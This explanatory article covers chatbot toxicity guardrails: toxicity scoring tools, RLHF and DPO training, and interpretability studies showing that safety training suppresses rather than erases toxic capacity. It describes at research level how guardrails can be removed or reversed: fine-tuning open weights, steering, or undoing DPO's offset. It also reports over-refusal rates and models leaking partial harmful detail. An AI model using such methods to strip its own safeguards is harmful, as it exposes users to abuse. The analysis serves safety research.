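# Guardrails against toxic output in chatbots, and whether they can be removed or reversed

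## What counts as toxic output, and what keeps a chatbot from producing it?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers. Toxic output is chatbot text that insults, threatens, demeans or sexually harasses someone, or expresses hatred of a group. A guardrail is anything a developer adds, inside the model or around it, to prevent unwanted output. How easily a guardrail can be removed depends mostly on who holds the model. Whether tampering only removes the guardrail or leaves the model more abusive than it was before developers added one is a separate question.

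### How a language model comes to write abuse

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text, and they change with every token.

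The lists of activations are long. In the two models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents, both free to download, every token carries 2,880 of them from one layer of the computation to the next. A direction is a pattern in such a list that corresponds to a trait, for instance toxicity. Researchers write it as a second list, *d*, of the same length as the activations, *a*. To see how strongly the trait is present they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

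*a · d* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

A high value along a toxicity direction suggests that the text is abusive or about to become so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights whenever it predicts the text badly. This produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given the first half of a sentence from an angry forum thread, it will write the kind of second half that such threads contain. Pre-training doesn't teach the model to avoid abuse. If the model gave insults too low a probability, it would predict angry threads less accurately, and training would correct this.

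A model can produce toxic output even if only a small share of its training text is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic scorer over the web pages used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found 4.3 percent of them toxic. The figure was 2.1 percent in a public replica of that collection. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined.

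In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested the link between training data and behaviour more directly. They trained the same model design on a full web collection and on versions without the documents that scored higher for toxicity. Given harmless prompts, the model trained on the full collection wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 44 percent of prompts, compared with 17 percent for the model trained on the most strictly filtered version. The strictest filter also removed 78 percent of the documents, so the two models differed in more than their exposure to toxic text. But milder filters gave intermediate results, as one would expect if the toxic text were responsible.

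### How researchers score toxicity

For most of the past decade, the usual tool for measuring toxicity was Perspective, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a short text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and tends to drive people out of a discussion. This definition includes rudeness that few people would call abuse.

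Welbl and colleagues point out that a higher score means only that the classifier is more certain a text is toxic, so a text at 0.7 is not necessarily more severe than one at 0.5. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real body of text.

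RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that Gehman and colleagues released with their paper, became the standard way to put a model in front of this scorer. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic in themselves and the rest look harmless. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of continuation *j* to prompt *i*, and there are *N* prompts, the two measures are:

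- average maximum toxicity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, the worst of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts;
- toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5, that is, for which at least one continuation counts as toxic.

GPT-3, the largest model in the study, had an average maximum toxicity score of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50 on harmless prompts. On toxic prompts, the score rose to 0.75 and the probability to 0.87. These figures are for base models from 2020, so they aren't a reliable guide to current chatbots.

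Both measures look at the worst of 25 attempts, so a toxicity probability of 0.50 means a 50 percent chance of at least one toxic text in 25, not that half of what the model writes is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent 2.7 percent chance of being toxic, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic text about half the time, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5. Real prompts vary widely in how likely they are to provoke toxic text, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the gap between the two rates. Measuring rare toxic replies makes sense for a service with millions of users, but it gives little information about typical replies.

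### What the scorers get wrong

People do not fully agree on what is toxic, which limits how accurate any toxicity scorer can be. When Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements of 100 GPT-2 texts with Perspective's and found 80 percent agreement.

Some of the errors affect particular groups more than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, all of which relied on comments that people had labelled toxic or not. For the methods that alter the model's predictions, they measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Under one method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and rose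 more than fourfold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. It also rose disproportionately on African-American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and because so much real abuse targets minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on those examples treats the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

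Welbl and colleagues found the same fault by asking people to read what the detoxified models had written. Human ratings and Perspective scores fell together across the methods they tried, which is good evidence that the reductions were real. But after the strongest interventions, human readers judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the texts scored above 0.5 from their most strictly filtered model, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". A small change in the score of a model that already produces little toxic text may therefore be mostly classifier error, so a study that reports one should have people read the texts.

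Scorers also miss some toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and they report that implied hatred tends to go undetected.

Toxicity scores also drift over time because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen by nearly half, to under 12,000, though the texts were identical. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used public benchmark, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored all the texts together. A before-and-after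 comparison within one study, using one version of the scorer, is much safer.

### What evaluators use in 2026

Perspective will shut down in a few weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, with no new requests after February 2026 and no help in moving to another tool. Two papers from January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, still rely on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that use or study the service, have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that later work can be compared against a fixed set.

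No single tool has replaced Perspective. Many evaluators now have another language model judge the text against written criteria. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with six categories: general abuse, severe abuse, obscenity, threats, personal insults and identity hate. *TriEval* (2026) uses a model as judge because Perspective could change between versions. A commercial judge model can also change when its owner updates it, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the judge's settings and instructions.

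Ready-made classifiers also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, classify text according to a policy the user writes, so two studies that use the same tool may measure different things.

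### Three layers of guardrail

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and other software. One layer of guardrails is in the model, and two are in the system.

The layer inside the model is behaviour trained into its weights. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller set of examples until it answers questions instead of continuing text. Part of this fine-tuning is safety training, which makes the model less likely to give abusive replies and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Any copy of the weights includes the resulting behaviour.

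Developers can also give a chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt, a text placed ahead of the user's first message that sets rules about role, tone and forbidden subjects. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It affects the activations, because the model processes it along with the rest of the conversation. Models give it priority because they are trained to. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to put system messages above developers' messages, and developers' messages above users'. A rule in the system prompt strongly influences a model but can fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user tried to get the model to write a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78 percent of the time, and o4-mini, a model that OpenAI hosted itself, passed 92 percent of the time.

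The outermost layer consists of filters, which are separate classifiers that check the user's message, the draft reply or both, and block what they flag. The International AI Safety Report rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them. Filters can also monitor more than text. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. A filter for toxic language works much like a toxicity scorer and can make the same mistakes about dialect and identity.

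Who can alter each layer depends on how people access the model. A hosted chatbot's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users only exchange text with it. With a fine-tuning service, customers submit training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them without handing over the weights. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model.

| Guardrail | Hosted chatbot | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
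|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Only the developer can change it | The customer can shift it through the choice of examples | Anyone with a copy can change it |
| System prompt | The developer writes it, or a business that builds on the model | The customer usually writes it, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the model writes it |
| Filters | The developer controls them | The developer controls them, and can screen the training examples too | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |

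The right-hand column shows why so much research on removing guardrails uses open-weight models. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that the company cannot add protections or withdraw access after release. Businesses that want the filtering OpenAI applies to its own products have to build it themselves. A fine-tuning service falls in between, because customers can change the model's behavior, but the company keeps its filters running and can close their accounts.

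### Removal, inversion and compliance

Someone tampering with a model's guardrails can remove or invert them. Removal makes the model behave as it did before safety training. Inversion reverses a guardrail's effect, so the model becomes more toxic than it was before that training.

Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, as released, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered it to 0.23, and the same kind of training on toxic text raised it to 0.77. Bringing the cleaned model back to 0.48 would have been removal, and 0.77 is well above that starting point. However, the toxic training began from the original GPT-2, not the cleaned version. The experiment therefore shows that further training can lower or raise toxicity, but not what toxic training does to a model that has already had safety training.

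To tell whether guardrails were removed or reversed, researchers need to know how toxic the model was before safety training. Comparing the tampered chatbot with the untampered one is not enough, because the toxicity score rises from near zero in either case. The base model is an awkward baseline because it continues text instead of answering requests. A fairer comparison would be a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request and has no safety training. Developers tend not to release these models. OpenAI, for example, made helpful-only versions of gpt-oss-120b for its own tests and kept them private.

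It also matters whether a study counted toxic language or compliance with dangerous requests. Toxicity depends on the words in a reply and compliance on what the reply helps someone do, so a courteous explanation of how to commit fraud complies without containing any toxic language. Researchers often use the StrongREJECT score to grade compliance from 0 to 1, based on how fully and usefully a reply complies with a harmful request. Toxicity and compliance overlap when the request is for abuse, such as a hateful post about a minority, but otherwise one can change without the other.

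In OpenAI's tests of two of its older models, for example, o4-mini was better than GPT-4o at withholding dangerous help but somewhat worse at keeping threats out of its replies. On a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use, o4-mini avoided unsafe output in 85 percent of cases involving violent wrongdoing, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4o. For threatening harassment, the figures were 70 percent for o4-mini and 75 percent for GPT-4o.

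Published safety testing now tends to focus on whether models comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's teams, for example, emphasize how GPT-6 Astra handles requests to plan violence or commit fraud in the company's September 2026 overview of the model. Studies of tampering also tend to focus on compliance, but a model that has started to answer dangerous questions may not have started to insult the person asking.

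## How do developers train a chatbot away from toxic language?

Developers make a chatbot less toxic mostly by fine-tuning a base model on examples of good replies and on judgements about which replies are better. Filtering abusive text out of the pre-training data also helps. Most laboratories have built on a sequence of training steps from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

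### Example replies

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to prompts. Some of the prompts were written by the contractors, and others came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the replies to about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pre-training, but with example replies instead of web text, and the model learns to answer in the tone of the examples.

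An example shows the model one acceptable reply, but not how bad the alternatives are. A set of polite answers contains neither mild sarcasm nor racial slurs, so the model can't learn from it that slurs are worse. Good replies also take a long time to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people's comparisons of replies are often easier to collect than expert examples.

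### Preference labels and the reward model

The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people rank them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of *K* replies contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 comparisons.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number instead of a next token. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*. In each pair, *y*⁺ is the reply that people preferred and *y*⁻ is the other one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring *y*⁺ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

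P(*y*⁺ preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one reply's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88 percent. Training minimises −log σ(gap), averaged over all the pairs, where the gap is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's. This raises the rewards of replies that people chose and lowers those of replies they rejected. If people usually reject insults, insults end up with low rewards, including many that nobody has labelled.

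A reward model reproduces its labellers' judgement, including their mistakes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They mainly spoke English, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. Xu and colleagues' finding about dialect also applies to reward models. If labellers mistake African-American English for abuse, the reward model will give it low scores and the chatbot will learn to avoid it.

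### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read these replies, so training can use far more of them than people could label. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

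Developers don't maximise the reward alone. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training examples, and a chatbot trained hard enough on its scores can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates, or give the same high-scoring reply again and again. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is normally the one they have already fine-tuned on example replies. If *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model in training, the quantity to maximise is:

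average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that the old one rarely gave. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

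*π*(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/*β*). Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If *π*\* denotes the right-hand side, the quantity to maximise for each prompt can be rewritten as *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). The first term doesn't depend on the new model *π*. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* maximises the whole expression.

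### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a prompt. It gives the toxic one 20 percent of the time and the polite one 80 percent. The reward model scores the toxic reply −1 and the polite reply +1, and *β* is 0.5.

| | Toxic reply | Polite reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 20% | 80% |
| Reward | −1 | +1 |
| exp(reward/*β*) | exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 | exp(2) ≈ 7.389 |
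| Old probability × exp(reward/*β*) | 0.027 | 5.911 |
| Probability after training | 0.46% | 99.54% |

The probability of the toxic reply falls to about 0.5 percent but not to zero. An exponential is always positive, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. The drift penalty keeps the probability above zero. At the optimum, the average reward is 0.991 and the penalty is 0.100, which leaves 0.891. A model that never gave the toxic reply would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.112, leaving a slightly lower total of 0.888.

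A weaker penalty removes more toxicity. The probability of the toxic reply falls to about 0.008 percent with *β* at 0.25, but only to 3.3 percent with *β* at 1. The result also depends on how likely the toxic reply was before training. If its probability had started at 90 percent, the same rewards with *β* at 0.5 would have left it at 14 percent, so the most toxicity would probably survive on the prompts that provoked the most before training.

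RealToxicityPrompts measures the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts. That chance falls less steeply, from over 99 percent to about 11 percent.

These figures illustrate the principle but do not predict any real model's behaviour, because a real chatbot has an enormous number of possible replies and training only approximates the optimum. The formula also holds when the signs of the rewards are reversed, and a later section works through that case.

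### InstructGPT's toxicity results

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, using both human raters and Perspective. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size.

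The most likely explanation is that training had mostly taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. It complied better than GPT-3 did whether it was asked to be respectful or biased. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

The result about bias matters for the difference between removing guardrails and inverting them, because InstructGPT wrote more toxic text on that instruction than its base model did, even though nobody had tampered with its weights. But its training aimed at general helpfulness and focused much less on safety than current training does, so the result is better evidence about instruction-following than about safety training.

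All this training took far less computation than pre-training. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Labellers preferred the new model's replies to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a training loop in which the chatbot keeps generating text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They start from the formula for the optimum and solve it for the reward:

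*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)) + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But it is the same for two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels out. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that depends only on the probabilities of the two replies under the old model and the new one:

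loss = −log σ(*β* log(*π*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − *β* log(*π*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)))

Training averages this over all the labelled pairs. The starting model appears in both ratios, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the drift penalty as implicit in the method.

The two replies from the worked example show that DPO and RLHF are designed to reach the same model. Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. At the RLHF optimum, the first term in the bracket is 0.11 and the second is −1.89. They differ by 2, as do the rewards of +1 and −1, and the loss for a pair in which people preferred the polite reply falls to 0.13.

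Training would settle at that gap if 88 percent of labellers preferred the polite reply. If all of them preferred it, the loss would keep falling as the toxic reply became rarer, and the result would depend on when the developer stopped training.

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with a standard algorithm, and it did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The results show that DPO is a practical substitute for RLHF, but the experiments didn't test toxicity.

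### Training from written principles

Labelling by hand is slow, and people who label abuse have to read it all day. A change of policy can also make the old labels wrong. Developers have therefore handed much of the labelling to language models that follow written instructions. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form of this, in which the only human supervision is a written rubric for the model that labels the replies.

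Anthropic introduced its version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, which is supervised, a model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), and rewrites the answer. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model, though people still supplied the helpfulness labels in the original experiments.

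In its 2024 method, rule-based rewards, OpenAI divides a policy into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. OpenAI combines the estimates in a weighted sum to get a safety score, then adds that score to an ordinary reward for helpfulness. A negative weight on the statement about judging the user can discourage moralising. Changing the policy requires new statements and weights instead of thousands of new labels.

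Both methods change the source of the reward but not the optimisation. The formula for the optimum still applies, so a toxic reply becomes rarer the lower it is scored by the model that applies the written rules.

### How laboratories train their models now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and measures how well each new model adheres to it. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on safety tests for a model released in September, describes how the company turns the Model Spec's principles for teenagers into stricter limits on sexual content and other subjects. OpenAI then trains the model to apply those limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18.

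Current OpenAI models also write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and the company trains them to use this reasoning to follow its policies. In 2024 it published one method for this, called deliberative alignment. Developers show a model the text of a policy while it writes practice answers, then keep the answers whose reasoning applies the policy well. They fine-tune the model on those answers with the policy text removed, so the model has to recall the policy itself. But reasoning takes time, and models do little of it in most ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT models released in August, reports that the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting to match ordinary use.

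Older safety training mostly taught a model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI has replaced this with what it calls safe completion, which judges the reply instead of the request. A reply that breaks the policy loses reward, and any other reply earns reward for being useful. For example, someone who asks for a post abusing immigrants could get help writing an argument about immigration policy without the abuse.

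Partial answers can give away too much. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5.1 (since followed by Fable 5.2) tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, mainly about illegal drugs. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still counted them as failures because its grading was deliberately strict.

Developers also train models on attempts to talk them out of their rules. OpenAI uses attacker models to write these attempts. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about moderately severe violence, GPT-6 Astra withheld unsafe help 95 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. However, half the prompts came from an attacker not used in training, which is better evidence that the resistance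 carries over to new attacks.

### Current scores for hate and harassment

OpenAI gives separate scores for hateful and harassing content in some of its reports. It takes difficult conversations from real use, runs the model without its outer filters, and reports the share of replies that don't break its policy. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI published these figures:

| Model | Harassment | Hate |
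|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.706 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.810 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.790 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.822 | 0.868 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment in a test that OpenAI built around conversations its existing models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of normal use, so the score doesn't mean that 18 percent of the model's replies to angry users are abusive. All four models still scored lower on harassment than on hate. GPT-5.5 also did worse on hate than the two models before it, so newer models don't always improve on this kind of content.

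The results table in the August report on the GPT-5.6 models has no row for harassment. On hate, OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 0.982 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.965. Every hate score in the table is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, and a test of 57 conversations would produce those scores with zero, one or two failures. If the test is that small, the models differ by only one or two replies. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on hate between either model and its predecessor.

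These scores can't safely be compared with April's, because OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time, so only scores from the same table are comparable. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations before August, scored 0.827 on hate when OpenAI first reported on it and 1.000 in the August table. GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 0.904 to 1.000 between the same two reports.

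Anthropic reports that, across 16 policy areas and seven languages combined, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt avoided helping with 94.67 percent of harmful requests, compared with 96.34 percent for Claude Opus 5. These figures measure compliance rather than toxic language. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Mythos 5, an earlier version, to speak as an extremist when a request looked academic.

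### Over-refusal

A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on all of these tests but would be useless to a moderator asking what a slur means or a novelist writing dialogue for a bully. Developers therefore measure over-refusal, the share of acceptable requests that a model declines, and treat it as a drawback of safety training.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt it uses on claude.ai. Adding the prompt raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67 to 99.53 percent, which means it prevented about nine in ten of the failures. It also raised refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects from 0 to 0.34 percent, or roughly one in 300. That seems a good trade-off, although the refusal rate could be higher for particular subjects or groups of users.

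In other fields, chatbots can wrongly refuse a larger share of benign requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its outer safeguards on. The system refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3 percent of the benign ones, down from 99 percent.

Developers can train against over-refusal with the same tools they use against toxicity. They add harmless requests that sound harmful to the training set and give the model a low reward for refusing them. Safe completion also helps, because a model that can leave out the objectionable part of an answer has less need to refuse the rest. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was safer than earlier models and less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-6 Luna, a smaller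 model whose resistance to adversarial prompts may come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds.

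## What changes inside a model when it becomes less toxic?

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows that training can make toxic replies rare without making them impossible. But it describes only what a model writes, and a model that rarely insults people may have lost the ability to do so or may still have it and seldom use it. A model that kept the ability would probably be easier to make toxic again. Most of the evidence suggests that trained chatbots do keep it. Newer evidence also suggests that safety training rearranges the weights behind harmful replies without deleting the ability to write them.

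### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

In an influential early paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers.

The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They ran GPT-2 on comments from a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments, which people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and averaged the last layer's activations over each comment to get a vector *a*. They then fitted a direction *d* so that a high value of *a · d* indicated a toxic comment. The probe correctly classified 94 percent of held-out comments.

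The researchers then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that push its activations in this direction. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights, a key *k* and a value *v*. If *x* is the list of activations reaching the neurons, together they add this to it:

*g*(*x · k*₁) *v*₁ + *g*(*x · k*₂) *v*₂ + … + *g*(*x · k*₄₀₉₆) *v*₄₀₉₆

The function *g* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves most negative ones close to zero. The key therefore determines how strongly a neuron fires, and the value determines what it adds. Lee and colleagues selected the neurons whose values were closest in direction to the probe, and checked which words those values made more likely. Most were obscenities, insults or sexual terms. Some neurons had a narrower range, such as one that promoted words like "arrogant" and "hypocritical".

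A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the direction affected GPT-2's writing. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke extremely toxic text, and scored the toxicity of the results with Perspective. Unaltered, GPT-2 scored 0.453. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer's activations as the model wrote, the score fell to 0.245. GPT-2 also became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6. This method is a form of steering, which can in principle either reduce or increase toxicity.

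### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic text. They had built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, though training levelled off after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and perplexity was about the same as under steering.

The weights barely changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model. The neurons that promoted toxic words still promoted them when they fired, but they fired less.

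The toxic neurons fired less because DPO had added an offset to the activations reaching them, a fairly consistent shift away from the neurons' keys. The offset came from many tiny changes in earlier layers, not from any single component. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contributed to it because an idle neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative output instead of zero, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction.

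Lee and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty explains this pattern, because it favours many small adjustments that leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. They didn't test this by training a model without the penalty.

Altering the trained model brought its toxicity score back to 0.458, almost exactly where GPT-2 started. The change therefore removed the guardrail but did not invert it.

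### Where most of the reduction comes from

Quietening a few toxic neurons explains only part of how DPO works. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the earlier analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, was also a co-author of this one.

They used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO and leaving everything else alone. If reducing the toxic neurons' activations explained DPO's effect, patching those neurons should have lowered toxicity about as much. The table gives their Detoxify scores, which are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores.

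| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, and about 3 percent in Llama and Gemma.

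Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the other neurons. If *m* is how strongly a neuron fires and *v* is its value, the neuron contributes *m*(*v · d*) to the toxicity direction *d*. A neuron whose value points towards toxicity therefore reduces it when *m* falls, and one whose value points away reduces it when *m* rises. Since *m* can start out positive or negative, Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduce toxicity into four groups, based on the direction of the value and the initial sign of *m*. All four groups contributed, although in GPT-2 nearly all of these neurons started with negative activations.

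DPO shifted between 52 and 58 percent of neurons away from toxicity and most of the rest towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. This probably explains why patching only the neurons that shifted away from toxicity lowered it further than DPO did in two of the models. The fourth column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the four groups contain every neuron that moved in the right direction, so patching them all was likely to have a large effect.

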